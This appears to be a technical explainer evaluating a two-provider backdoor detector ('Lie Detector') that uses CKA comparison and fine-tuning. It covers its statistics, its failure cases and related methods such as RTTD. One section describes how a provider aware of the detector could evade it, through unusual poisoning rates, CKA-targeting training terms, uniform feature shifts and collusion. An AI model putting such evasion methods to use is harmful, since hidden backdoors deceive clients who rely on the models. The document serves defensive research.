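The squares of model B's values add up to 12. Multiplying each of these values by model A's value for the same input and adding the results gives 1 + 1 − 1 + 3 = 4. The CKA between the models is therefore 4² / (4 × 12), or about 0.33. The score is low because model A divides the inputs into two pairs, while model B groups three of them and separates the fourth.

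Rotating the features does not affect CKA. A rotation or reflection multiplies $X$ by a matrix $Q$ for which $QQ^\top$ is the identity matrix, and the table of dot products stays the same:

$$(XQ)(XQ)^\top=XQQ^\top X^\top=XX^\top$$

Reordering the features is a special case of this, so the order in which a network stores its features doesn't affect the score. Multiplying every feature by $c$ doesn't affect it either, because that multiplies both the top and the bottom of the formula by $c^2$. A model that gave −2, −2, 2, 2 would therefore still score 1 with model A.

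CKA does change if some features are stretched more than others, and Kornblith and colleagues consider this necessary. They proved that a score that stays the same under every reversible linear transformation can't distinguish between models with at least as many independent features as inputs. *Lie Detector* uses about 1,000 inputs, and many network layers have more than 1,000 features, so such a score would be useless for those layers.

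Subtracting the averages can hide a backdoor, however. Suppose a trigger adds 10 to model A's feature for every input, giving 9, 9, 11, 11. After centring, the values are −1, −1, 1, 1 again, so the CKA with an untouched copy of model A is still 1. But if the model chooses between two classes by checking whether the feature is positive, the trigger puts all four inputs in the same class.

If the trigger sends every input to the same point, giving values such as 10, 10, 10, 10, all the centred values are zero and the formula gives 0/0, so CKA is undefined. Real backdoors can come close to this. In one backdoored encoder that Feng and colleagues examined, the average similarity between triggered images was 0.99. CKA then depends on the tiny differences that remain, because it ignores scale. The values 9.99, 9.99, 10.01, 10.01 have a CKA of 1 with model A, while 10, 10, 10, 10.01 have a CKA of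 0.33, although both sets are almost constant.

### Does similar behaviour follow from similar features?

Wang and colleagues justify their use of CKA with a statement that they call Theorem 1. It concerns two models trained independently on the same dataset, possibly with different objectives or architectures:

$$\rho_{task}(f_1,f_2)\propto\mathrm{CKA}(\Phi_{f_1},\Phi_{f_2})$$

Here $\Phi_{f_1}$ and $\Phi_{f_2}$ are the models' features, and $\rho_{task}$ measures how consistently the models perform on later tasks. Wang and colleagues add that a higher CKA implies more similar decision boundaries and behaviour. They state the theorem without deriving it, and it can't be true in general. Suppose a model C gives the values −1, −1, 1, 5. If the sign of the feature determines the class, models A and C agree on every input, but their CKA is only 0.67.

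Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that this gap can be much larger. Divide the inputs into two groups, and let the smaller group $S$ contain a share $\rho$ of them. Then move one group's features far away from the other's, in any direction. The CKA between the original and altered features approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\mathbb{E}_{x\in S}[x]\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert x\rVert^2\big]}\cdot\sqrt{d}$$

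where $x$ stands for an input's original centred features and $d$ is roughly the number of directions in which the features vary. For model A, moving only the fourth input gives $\rho=1/4$, and the other factors equal 1, so the limit is 1/3. This is the score from the example with model B, whose values have the pattern that model A's would approach if the fourth input moved very far away.

With 1,000 inputs, half at −1 and half at 1, moving a single input far enough would lower the CKA to about 0.001. The models' answers can stay the same, because the movement doesn't affect the next layer if that layer's weights are at right angles to it. Davari and colleagues also developed an optimization method that raises or lowers CKA with little effect on a network's behaviour. They cite earlier work showing the opposite error, where removing low-variance directions from the features hardly changed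 CKA but greatly reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on them.

Theorem 1 might still be a useful rule of thumb for ordinary models. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea on 64 vision models and 23 datasets in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, which Wang and colleagues cite. For each pair of models, they compared CKA with the difference in accuracy. On datasets with closely related classes, pairs with similar features also had similar accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, the relationship was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar features. Wang and colleagues use ImageNet in some of their tests.

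Similar accuracy does not guarantee similar behaviour either. Two models that each classify 90% of images correctly could still disagree on up to 20% of the images. The study by Ciernik and colleagues compared models on ordinary images, so it provides no direct evidence about triggers.

Other evidence is similarly mixed. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, found little research on whether models with similar features also behave similarly, and found that no measure of feature similarity was consistently best. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared CKA with stitching, which joins the front of one network to the back of another and tests whether the combination works. It concluded that CKA values have no intuitive meaning and that the results of one CKA variant can differ considerably from the corresponding stitching results.

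Theorem 1 is therefore an assumption with some support on certain datasets. *Lie Detector* can work without it, as long as a real trigger makes a backdoored model's features diverge from a clean model's much more than other small changes do.

### Stage one: finding a change that separates the models

Like Neural Cleanse, the search adjusts a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$. It applies the same candidate trigger to about 1,000 clean examples, turning each example $x$ into an altered input $x'$. Wang and colleagues measure the disagreement between the models with

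$$\mathcal L_{CKA}=1-\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_1K_2)}{\lVert K_1\rVert_F\,\lVert K_2\rVert_F}$$

where $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the two models' tables of dot products at a chosen layer. Their notation refers to a single altered input, but a table of relationships between inputs requires a batch.

The formula equals one minus CKA if the tables are centred, but the equation does not show this step. For the trigger that added 10 to every feature, comparing the shifted features with the unshifted ones gives a loss of 0 with centring and 0.99 without it. Anyone reproducing the method would need to know whether the experiments used centring.

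The objective also contains an output-distribution term, $\mathcal L_{OD}$, whose form depends on the learning paradigm. Wang and colleagues reason that a trigger makes a backdoored model strongly favour the attacker's target, while a clean model spreads its answers more evenly.

| Learning paradigm | Output-distribution term for one example | Effect of minimizing it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | $-\ell_{CE}(f(x'),y)$ | Moves the prediction away from class $y$ |
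| Self-supervised | $\ell_{Sim}(f(x'),f(y))$ | Makes the altered input's features less similar to those of its match $y$, such as a caption |
| Autoregressive | $\sum_t\ell_{AR}\big(f(x')^{(t)},\hat y^{(t)}\big)$ | Makes the target sequence $\hat y$ more likely |

The supervised version is ambiguous. Wang and colleagues describe $y$ as the target label and say that the term ensures the altered input is classified as $y$. But minimizing a negative loss maximizes the loss, so the minus sign pushes the classification away from $y$. The formula works as written if $y$ is the correct class, and the search is then for any change that causes errors. If $y$ is the target class, the minus sign must be removed, and a client that doesn't know the target would have to repeat the search for each class, as Neural Cleanse does.

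For autoregressive models, $\hat y^{(t)}$ is token $t of the attacker's target sequence. A client doesn't normally know this sequence, and the two stages as described don't include a step for finding it. The client could instead push the model away from a correct description of the picture, as in the self-supervised version. The mask and pattern apply to pixels, so the search doesn't look for triggers in the text of a question.

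Wang and colleagues combine the terms as

$$\min_{m,p}\ \alpha\,\mathcal L_{CKA}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{OD}+\lambda\big(\lVert m\rVert_1+\lVert p\rVert_1\big)$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are weights. This equation conflicts with their explanation, which says that the search maximizes the CKA loss to bring out differences between the models. Minimizing $\mathcal L_{CKA}$ would make the models' features more similar. The evident intent is to minimize CKA itself:

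$$\min_{m,p}\ \alpha\,\mathrm{CKA}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{OD}+\lambda\big(\lVert m\rVert_1+\lVert p\rVert_1\big)$$

The L1 penalty favours small changes. Neural Cleanse and DECREE, the encoder detector of Feng and colleagues, penalise only the mask, but *Lie Detector* also penalises the pattern. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a bright patch receives a larger penalty than a dark one of the same size. The search may then return a dark substitute even if the attacker used a white square.

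The remaining two terms, output and CKA, each make up for a weakness in the other. Without the output term, the search could lower CKA by moving a few images a long way in one model's feature space, as in the proof by Davari and colleagues, without changing the model's answers. Without the CKA term, the search could find a pattern that fools both models, such as a wing-like shape that makes both classify a frog as an airplane. If such a pattern affects both models' features in much the same way, CKA stays high, and the CKA term steers the search toward other patterns.

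The output term refers to only one model, $f$. A client that suspects neither provider in particular would presumably run the search twice, once with each model as $f$. According to Wang and colleagues, this stage filters out pairs in which both models are clean and identifies pairs in which at least one has a backdoor. They don't specify how low CKA must be for a pair to count as suspicious.

They do report CKA values at four depths in two kinds of network:

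| Layer | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, backdoored | CLIP, clean | CLIP, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.974 | 0.945 | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| 2 | 0.936 | 0.768 | 0.853 | 0.632 |
| 3 | 0.901 | 0.542 | 0.810 | 0.497 |
| 4 | 0.872 | 0.427 | 0.795 | 0.314 |

At layer 1 of ResNet-18, an image classifier, the clean and backdoored values differ by only 0.03. At layer 4 they differ by 0.45, so Wang and colleagues use that layer for the search. They suggest that deeper layers represent more abstract information about meaning, which a trigger distorts. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained without backdoors on different datasets had similar early layers but not similar later ones, so poisoned data might also affect the later layers more.

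These values support the idea that a backdoor lowers CKA, but each is a single figure that doesn't show how much CKA varies between pairs of models. A client also couldn't safely treat 0.872 as normal for its own models, because Ciernik and colleagues found that the CKA of the same two models can change considerably between datasets, especially for pairs with moderate similarity. It could instead measure CKA on its own clean images and then on the same images with the recovered change. This would show how much the change affects the two models, but the client would still have to decide how large a drop is suspicious.

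### Stage two: testing the change after more training

A change that fools only one of the models may be a universal adversarial perturbation rather than a backdoor trigger. These perturbations can also cause false alarms in single-model searches. Comparing two models does not rule out every false alarm, because two models without backdoors can be vulnerable to different perturbations.

Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tune both models on 10% of the client's clean dataset, using the usual loss for the models' learning paradigm. For CIFAR-10, this would be 5,000 images. The client has to run this training itself or pay someone it trusts, because a dishonest provider could return any model.

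The client then measures the attack success rate (ASR) of the trigger it recovered in stage one, before and after fine-tuning. It flags the original model $f$ if the fine-tuned model $f'$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{ASR}(f)-\mathrm{ASR}(f')>0.2$$

The threshold is a drop of 20 percentage points in a recovered pattern's success rate after fine-tuning. If a pattern makes a model classify 95% of images as "airplane" before fine-tuning and 40% afterwards, the drop is 55 points, so the client flags the model. If the success rate falls from 90% to 82%, the client treats the pattern as an ordinary adversarial perturbation. A pattern that works on fewer than 20% of images before fine-tuning can never lead to a flag, even if fine-tuning removes its effect completely.

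The test should work because the two kinds of change depend on different things the model has learned. A perturbation that resembles wings exploits features the model uses to recognise real airplanes. Fine-tuning on clean images of airplanes reinforces those features, so the perturbation should still work afterwards. The link between a trigger and its target class comes from the poisoned examples, and clean images do not reinforce it. The trigger should therefore become less effective as fine-tuning changes the weights that produce the link.

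But clean images also don't directly train the model to remove the link, because they don't contain the trigger. The backdoor weakens only as a side effect of other changes to the weights, so brief training at a low learning rate could leave it almost intact. Long training at a high rate could also defeat an adversarial perturbation, because the search fitted that pattern to the model's exact weights. The client would then flag an honest provider. The learning rate and the number of training steps matter as much as the 20-point threshold, because using 10% of the data does not determine how far the weights will move.

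The criterion also treats a durable backdoor as harmless. BadCLIP was designed to survive fine-tuning on clean data, and the zero-gradient network described by Goldwasser and colleagues would not change during fine-tuning. If the client recovered a working trigger for that network, the trigger's success rate would be the same before and after fine-tuning, so the client would dismiss the backdoor as an adversarial perturbation.

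## How well the two-provider comparison works and when it fails

Wang and colleagues tested *Lie Detector* on two image classifiers (ResNet-18 and VGG16), on CLIP and CoCoOp, and on two vision-language models (LLaVA and Mini-GPT4). The main tests used 20 clean and 20 backdoored ResNet-18 models for each attack, and 10 of each for CLIP and LLaVA. By default, the attacker altered 10% of the training examples.

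The table gives representative results. Each cell shows the share of backdoored models that the detector caught, then its false positive rate, both in percent. A dash marks a combination that Wang and colleagues did not report.

| Model and dataset | Attack | Neural Cleanse | TED | MM-BD | DECREE | SEER | Lie Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | BadNets | 77.5 / 10 | 92.5 / 5 | 95 / 0 | 97.5 / 0 | – | 100 / 0 |
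| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | Blended | 15 / 30 | 87.5 / 10 | 92.5 / 5 | 95 / 0 | – | 100 / 0 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | ISSBA | 10 / 40 | 90 / 10 | 95 / 5 | 92.5 / 10 | – | 97.5 / 5 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | BadNets | – | 60 / 15 | 67.5 / 10 | 72.5 / 10 | 95 / 0 | 95 / 0 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | BadCLIP | – | 37.5 / 30 | 42.5 / 30 | 45 / 20 | 87.5 / 10 | 90 / 5 |
| LLaVA, COCO | VL-Trojan | – | 10 / 50 | 15 / 45 | 60 / 40 | 80 / 15 | 95 / 5 |
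| LLaVA, Flickr-30K | Shadowcast | – | 10 / 50 | 10 / 45 | 45 / 35 | 80 / 10 | 90 / 5 |

*Lie Detector* did far better than Neural Cleanse, although both search for a mask and a pattern. The difference is largest for ISSBA, whose trigger varies from image to image, so *Lie Detector* must have found a substitute trigger with a similar effect. But MM-BD and DECREE, which need only one model, caught at least 92.5% of the backdoors in the same three tests, so paying for a second provider added few detections on these classifiers.

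Wang and colleagues report gains over the best existing detectors for supervised, self-supervised and autoregressive learning of 4.4%, 1.7% and 10.6% in the proceedings, and of 5.4%, 1.6% and 11.9% in the preprint's abstract. These figures are differences in percentage points. For self-supervised and autoregressive learning, the preprint's detailed results fit the published figures better than those in its own abstract. *Lie Detector* averages 95.0% on CLIP and SEER 93.3%, a gap of 1.7 points, and on LLaVA the averages are 91.9% and 81.3%, a gap of 10.6 points. For supervised learning, the detailed results match the abstract's 5.4 points, with *Lie Detector* at 99.6% and DECREE at 94.2%, so the published 4.4 probably reflects revised results or a different baseline.

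### How fair the comparison is

TED flagged half of the clean LLaVA models but only 10% of the backdoored ones. Reversing every verdict would catch 90% of the backdoored models with the same 50% false positive rate. Results this far below chance suggest that TED did not transfer well to these models. TED checks individual inputs, so judging a whole model requires combining scores from several inputs. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), which also detects backdoors by comparing models, aggregated the scores of a different input-level detector, SCALE-UP, over a set of test inputs. The method of combining scores can affect the result as much as the detector itself.

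MM-BD has a similar problem because it needs a list of classes, which LLaVA lacks. The ResNet-18 comparison also includes NAD, which was designed to remove backdoors rather than detect them. SEER is the most useful baseline for the multimodal models because it searches for an image trigger and a target text together. Wang and colleagues describe *Lie Detector* as the first method to detect backdoors effectively in multimodal large language models, but SEER detected 80% to 85% of the backdoors in the same tests.

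The 90% detection rate for Shadowcast is weak evidence that comparing two models can catch poisoning without a trigger. Shadowcast, as its designers describe it, adds no trigger, so a trigger search has nothing to recover. But Wang and colleagues list a 50 × 50 pixel trigger for it in one experiment and mention adapting some attacks to these models, so they may have tested a version with a patch added.

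All the autoregressive tests used models that take images, so a client that orders a text-only language model has no result to rely on.

*Lie Detector* caught 100% of the ResNet-18 and VGG16 models backdoored with BadNets, but 90% of the larger LLaVA models and 80% of the larger Mini-GPT4 models backdoored with VL-Trojan. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the method reaches 100% detection with no false alarms across architectures of very different sizes. Because the attacks also differed, these results do not show whether size itself makes detection harder.

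### What each stage contributes

Wang and colleagues measured the value of fine-tuning by running the trigger search with and without stage two. With the search alone, the false positive rate was 10% for ResNet-18, 30% for Mini-GPT4 and 20% for each of the other four models. Adding stage two cut all six rates to zero without losing any detections. In the main tests, though, the complete method's false positive rate on LLaVA averaged 5% and reached 10%.

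*Lie Detector* caught between 90% and 95% of the BadCLIP backdoors in CLIP and 100% of those in CoCoOp, although BadCLIP resists fine-tuning and so might have been expected to get past stage two. One possible reason is that the test measures the trigger the client recovered, which may weaken during fine-tuning even if the attacker's own trigger keeps working. Another is that the fine-tuning in these tests was stronger than the kind BadCLIP resists.

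Wang and colleagues also replaced CKA with three other similarity measures and found that CKA worked best, especially on LLaVA. These experiments all kept the second model. Running the same search and fine-tuning on a single model, without the CKA term, would show how much the second provider contributes. If that version performed nearly as well, the client could avoid paying for the second training run.

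### How much 20 models can prove

Even a perfect score on 20 models is consistent with a true detection rate well below 100%. If a detector catches each backdoored model with probability $p$, it catches all 20 with probability $p^{20}$. For a true rate of 83%, this is

$$0.83^{20}\approx 0.024$$

A 95% confidence interval excludes any detection rate that would produce a result at least this high, or at least this low, less than 2.5% of the time. For 20 detections out of 20, the interval runs from about 83% to 100%. For nine out of ten, it runs from 56% to nearly 100%.

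The uncertainty about false alarms is just as large. A detector with an actual false positive rate of 31% would pass ten clean models in a row about 2.4% of the time, since $0.69^{10}\approx 0.024$. Seeing no false alarms among ten clean models is therefore consistent with an actual rate of up to about 31%, and seeing none among 20 is consistent with a rate of up to about 17%.

These intervals also affect the comparison with other detectors. If each of the four LLaVA tests used ten backdoored models, the 10.6-point lead over SEER amounts to about four models out of 40. If the detectors had been tested on separate samples, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in six. But Wang and colleagues presumably ran both on the same models, so counting the models that only one detector got right would give better evidence than comparing the averages.

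Some of the percentages cannot come from testing each model once. With 20 backdoored models, the detection rate would be a multiple of 5%, so 97.5% would mean catching 19.5 models. With ten clean models, the false positive rate would be a multiple of 10%, but several of the rates for CLIP and LLaVA are 5% or 15%.

The "detection success rate" might be the overall accuracy on all 40 ResNet-18 models, which would change in steps of 2.5 percentage points. This interpretation fits the 97.5% for *Lie Detector* on ISSBA, which would mean one false alarm and no missed backdoors. It doesn't fit the 15% in the table for Neural Cleanse on Blended. Neural Cleanse had a false positive rate of 30% there, so it correctly passed 14 of the 20 clean models, and those alone would make its overall accuracy at least 35%.

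The reported figures fit better if they are averages over repeated tests. Two tests per model would explain the ResNet-18 figures, and four would explain all the CLIP and LLaVA figures except DECREE's 87%, which may be a misprint for 87.5%. Repeated tests of the same model usually agree, so the sample would still be much closer to 20 models than to 40.

The intervals describe how the method would perform on more models of the same kind, trained with the same attacks and at the same poisoning rate. Testing more of these models, however many, would not show how the method performs on other attacks.

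### How many alarms are correct

A client cares less about the detection rate than about whether to believe an alarm. Suppose that one model in 100 has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 95% of backdoored models and flags 5% of clean ones. These rates are close to the LLaVA averages. Of 10,000 models, 100 have backdoors and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean models. The share of alarms that are correct is

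$$\frac{95}{95+495}\approx 16\%$$

The share of alarms that are correct depends much more on the false positive rate than on the detection rate. Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase this share only to about 17%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.5% would increase it to 66%. If the false positive rate were actually 31%, only 3% of alarms would be correct. To show that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need to test about 370 clean models without a false alarm.

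The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common backdoors are. If one model in ten had a backdoor, 68% of alarms would be correct at the original error rates. A client might have reason to expect a rate that high if, for example, a provider's price is suspiciously low, but nobody has good figures on how often providers plant backdoors.

Buying two models also gives the client two chances of a false alarm. If both providers are honest and each model has a 5% false positive rate, the client has about a 10% chance of wrongly flagging at least one model, assuming the errors are independent. At these rates, an alarm is a reason to investigate further, for example by examining the recovered trigger or repeating the test with other clean images, but it isn't enough to accuse the provider of fraud.

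### The four possible pairs

Both models may be clean, one may have a backdoor, or both may have backdoors, with the same trigger or different ones. If each provider had an independent 1% chance of delivering a backdoored model, about 9,801 of 10,000 pairs would be clean, 198 would have one backdoored model, and one would have two.

Wang and colleagues count results by model, and their tables have no separate figures for pairs in which both models have backdoors, so the outcome for those pairs has to be inferred from how the algorithm works.

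**When both models are clean**, the comparison should raise no alarm. The search may find a natural weakness that only one model has, but stage two removes most of these false alarms if fine-tuning leaves natural weaknesses in place. An honest provider that trained for too few steps could still cause a false alarm, because its model may change a great deal during fine-tuning and lose a natural weakness.

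**One model has a backdoor.** Wang and colleagues designed the method for this pair, and the search should find the trigger or something similar.

The disagreement does not show which provider cheated, because CKA gives the same score whichever model comes first. If the models are classifiers, the client's labels help a little. If a patch on a picture of a frog makes model A classify it as "airplane" while model B still classifies it as "frog", the client knows that A is wrong. But an honestly trained model can also mislabel an image altered to fool it. Encoders output lists of numbers, and the client has no correct output to compare them with. The client therefore needs stage two.

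Engineers who run two versions of a safety program have the same difficulty, and they often avoid it with a safe fallback. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives the example of the Airbus A310, which used two programs to control its slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay, and backup procedures let the aircraft land safely. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and any disagreement turned the lights red.

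A client could reject both models whenever they disagree suspiciously. But it would have paid for two models without getting a usable one, and an honest provider would lose a contract because of a dishonest one. A provider could also exploit this policy to get a competitor's model rejected.

**Both models have backdoors with different triggers.** Suppose a yellow square makes model A answer "airplane" and a blue stripe makes model B answer "ship". Neither model responds to the other's trigger, so either pattern makes the models disagree. A single search will return only one pattern, probably the easier one to find. If it returns the yellow square, stage two will flag A but not B, because B never responded to the square and its success rate can't fall by 20 points. The client may then conclude that B is safe and deploy it.

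Running the search in both directions, with each model in turn as the suspect, reduces this risk. Even then, the client should not trust B just because the comparison exposed A.

**Both models have the same backdoor.** If the yellow square makes both models answer "airplane", it may also change their features in similar ways. CKA then stays high, and the search moves away from the square as it would from a natural weakness that both models share. The search could still occasionally find the square because the output term rewards changed answers, but the CKA term makes this less likely.

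The two providers' backdoors have to match closely for the comparison to miss them. If the same trigger square makes provider A's model answer "airplane" and provider B's model answer "ship", the models disagree and the search can find it.

### How two providers can share a backdoor

Two attackers who choose triggers separately are unlikely to choose the same one, so a shared backdoor usually has a common cause. Several such causes are plausible.

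Shared pretrained weights are probably the most common link between providers. A client that orders an adapted version of LLaVA or CLIP may receive two models built from the same downloaded file. Any backdoor in that file can pass to both, just as classifiers built on a BadEncoder encoder inherit its backdoor. The comparison can still reveal a backdoor that one provider added during its own training. Such a backdoor may even be easier to detect, because two honestly trained models that start from the same weights should have similar features.

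The client could ask each provider to start from a different base model. This removes one common cause, but the honest models would then differ more, so the client would have to distinguish a backdoor from greater normal variation. CKA can compare different architectures, but Wang and colleagues report results for one architecture at a time, so they don't measure how well the comparison would work on two models with different architectures.

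The providers may also share a subcontractor or data supplier. Two consultancies in different countries could pass the work to the same training company, or buy extra data from the same source. If the subcontractor trained both models on the same poisoned data with different random seeds, the weights would differ as they would after two honest runs, so comparing the files would not reveal their common origin.

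Even a small risk from a shared supplier can matter more than the risk that both providers cheat independently. Suppose each provider has a 1% chance of delivering a backdoored model, and a tenth of that risk comes from a supplier that both use. In 10,000 orders, the supplier would put the same backdoor in both models about ten times. Both providers would cheat independently in about one order, and they would probably choose different triggers.

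Finally, the providers may collude. They need only agree on a trigger and a target, and one could send the other its poisoned dataset. The client can make this harder by choosing the second provider itself and keeping the choice secret. That doesn't help if both companies have the same owner, or if the client published a call for bids that shows which providers were interested.

### Programs that fail together

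Software engineers once assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. If three versions each failed independently on one input in 1,000, two or more would fail together on about three inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with 27 programs written by students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Programs had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and each then ran on a million more.

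The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would be expected to fail on the same test about 126 times if failures were independent. This happened 1,255 times, which is 100.51 standard deviations above the prediction, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

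The shared mistakes came from parts of the problem that were hard for everyone. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so they did not come from one school's teaching.

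Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the application they had tested and did not reject N-version programming altogether. Some of its supporters attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused critics of making inaccurate statements about the experiment.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents and got a similar result. They gave the same specification to agents built on 23 models from several companies and had them write programs in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance test. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to difficult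 or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson found no such ambiguity behind the faults in their experiment.

Redundancy still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 times in the million tests, while a majority vote of three programs failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed.

The benefit of comparing versions depends on where they come from. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models solve 224 programming problems. Majority voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the programming language or the prompt. For outsourced training,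 this suggests that using a different base model would increase independence more than using a provider in a different country, though nobody seems to have tested that directly.

These studies concern accidental errors, which are only partly comparable to backdoors. When two honest models share a natural weakness, the client benefits because the weakness does not cause a false alarm. The two-provider comparison misses an attack only when the models share a backdoor. Knight and Leveson's experiment therefore gives no estimate of how often two providers will deliver the same backdoor, but it does show that separate organisations and a ban on communication are poor evidence of independence.

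Testing for independence directly is also impractical when the events are rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures for software that must almost never fail. The shared supplier in the earlier example would cause one shared backdoor in 1,000 orders. A client would have to place about 3,000 orders for a 95% chance of receiving at least one pair of models with the same backdoor, and the comparison would probably not identify that pair.

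### A provider that knows about the test

Wang and colleagues assume the provider is unaware of the detector, so their results do not cover attacks designed to evade it. They say existing detectors struggle with "adaptive backdoor attacks" such as ISSBA, but ISSBA dates from 2021, so its designers could not have adapted it to *Lie Detector*. No one appears to have published an attack that targets *Lie Detector* or an independent replication of its results.

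A provider is well placed to prepare such an attack because it already has the client's dataset and recipe. It can train a clean model as a stand-in for the other provider's, run the published algorithm on the clean and backdoored models, and adjust its attack until the backdoored model passes. This requires at least one extra training run, which may cost little compared with what the backdoor is worth.

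Even a provider that only poisons data could vary the poisoning rate. The default rate in these tests is 10%, or 5,000 altered images on CIFAR-10. That is high; Shejwalkar and colleagues planted a working backdoor by poisoning 0.2% of the unlabelled data. In tests by Yan and colleagues, unusually light and unusually heavy training both defeated detectors. They could also defeat *Lie Detector*, because it also follows gradients to find a trigger. A weakly trained backdoor may also change the features too little to lower CKA noticeably.

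A training-level adversary could also target CKA by adding a term to the training objective that keeps the triggered features close to those of its stand-in model. If the client's version of CKA subtracts averages, the adversary could instead train the trigger to shift the features of every image by the same amount. The output term might still expose the trigger, but the comparison between models would contribute little.

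The test in stage two can miss backdoors in models that write text, because it counts an attack as successful only if the output matches the target. The LessWrong post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* points out that this measure treats a backdoor as removed if the model changes "I am sorry" to "We are sorry" in an otherwise identical refusal. In the post, one removal technique that looked 95% effective was only 46% effective under a different measure.

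*Lie Detector* would treat a slight change of wording after fine-tuning as a sharp fall in the success rate. If the model has a backdoor, the client will correctly flag it but may wrongly believe that fine-tuning has removed the backdoor, and keep the fine-tuned version. If the model is clean and the search has found only an adversarial perturbation, the same change could lead the client to accuse an honest provider. Counting paraphrases of the target as successes would reduce both errors, but the client would then have to decide how close a paraphrase must be to count.

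## Adding more providers, a trusted reference or a referee

A client comparing models from two providers has no majority to side with when the models disagree, and may see no disagreement if both contain the same backdoor. Hiring more providers can supply a majority. The client can instead compare the suspect model with one it already trusts, or check the training process rather than the finished model.

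### Repeating short stretches of training

Jia and colleagues have several providers repeat parts of the training, a method they call RTTD (Replicate Training To Detect). One provider, the primary, trains the whole model in sub-runs of $k$ steps and returns the weights after each one. For a few randomly chosen sub-runs, the client sends the starting weights to the other providers, which repeat the $k$ steps. Results from honest providers should differ only by chance, for example because the data came in a different order. A provider that also used the sub-run to teach the model a backdoor should return a model that differs more.

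The client measures the distance between every pair of returned models and has to assume that at least $b$ providers are honest. Since $b$ honest providers form $b(b-1)/2$ pairs, RTTD sorts all the distances and finds the $b(b-1)/2$ consecutive values with the smallest variance. It treats this cluster as the normal range of distances between two honest models.

Suppose there are four providers, A to D, of which at least three are honest, and the distances are

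A–B 0.10, B–C 0.11, A–C 0.12, B–D 0.45, A–D 0.60, C–D 0.80

Three honest providers form three pairs, and the three distances closest to one another are 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. An honest provider has at least two honest partners, so at least two of its distances should fall in this range. A, B and C each have two such distances and D has none, so D is the suspect.

RTTD makes this comparison with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing two sets of numbers at least this different if both came from the same distribution. RTTD compares the cluster with $b-1$ of the provider's own distances and flags the provider if the p-value is below 0.01.

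The distance is usually Zest, which compares how models behave. Zest hides random segments of a reference image, records the model's outputs and fits a linear model to estimate how much each segment contributes to each class. It collects these estimates from many images into a list, the model's signature, and computes the cosine distance between two models' signatures.

In the main experiments, eight of the 16 providers were honest and the other eight each planted a different backdoor. Over 15 runs with different datasets and settings, RTTD got 239 of 240 classifications right, and its only error was a false alarm. The runs reused the same eight attacks, so they are weaker evidence about new attacks than 240 independent tests would be. RTTD also classified all five providers correctly in a test on BERT, a language model fine-tuned to classify news articles.

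Each verdict covers only one sub-run. When the starting weights already contained a backdoor, RTTD did not flag the honest providers that continued from them. This is fair to those providers, but the client therefore won't learn of a backdoor that the primary planted in an earlier, unchecked sub-run.

RTTD works less well when honest results vary a lot. Its accuracy fell to 74.0% for a sub-run that started from random weights. A learning rate ten times higher also spread the honest models too far apart to form a clear cluster. Jia and colleagues consider both problems minor because later training tends to erase a backdoor planted so early and the client sets the learning rate.

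### Why three providers are not enough

Jia and colleagues found that RTTD needed about six honest providers, whether the total was eight or 22, to exceed 95% accuracy. The main reason is the size of the samples. Even if every distance in the cluster is smaller than every one of the provider's, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on sets of $u$ and $v$ values cannot give a p-value below

$$\frac{2\,u!\,v!}{(u+v)!}$$

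With three honest providers, the test compares the cluster's three distances with two of the tested provider's, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.2. With four, it is 0.024. Both are above the threshold of 0.01, so RTTD could never flag a provider in either case. With five, the lowest possible p-value is 0.002, which leaves little room for noise, and with six it is about 0.0001.

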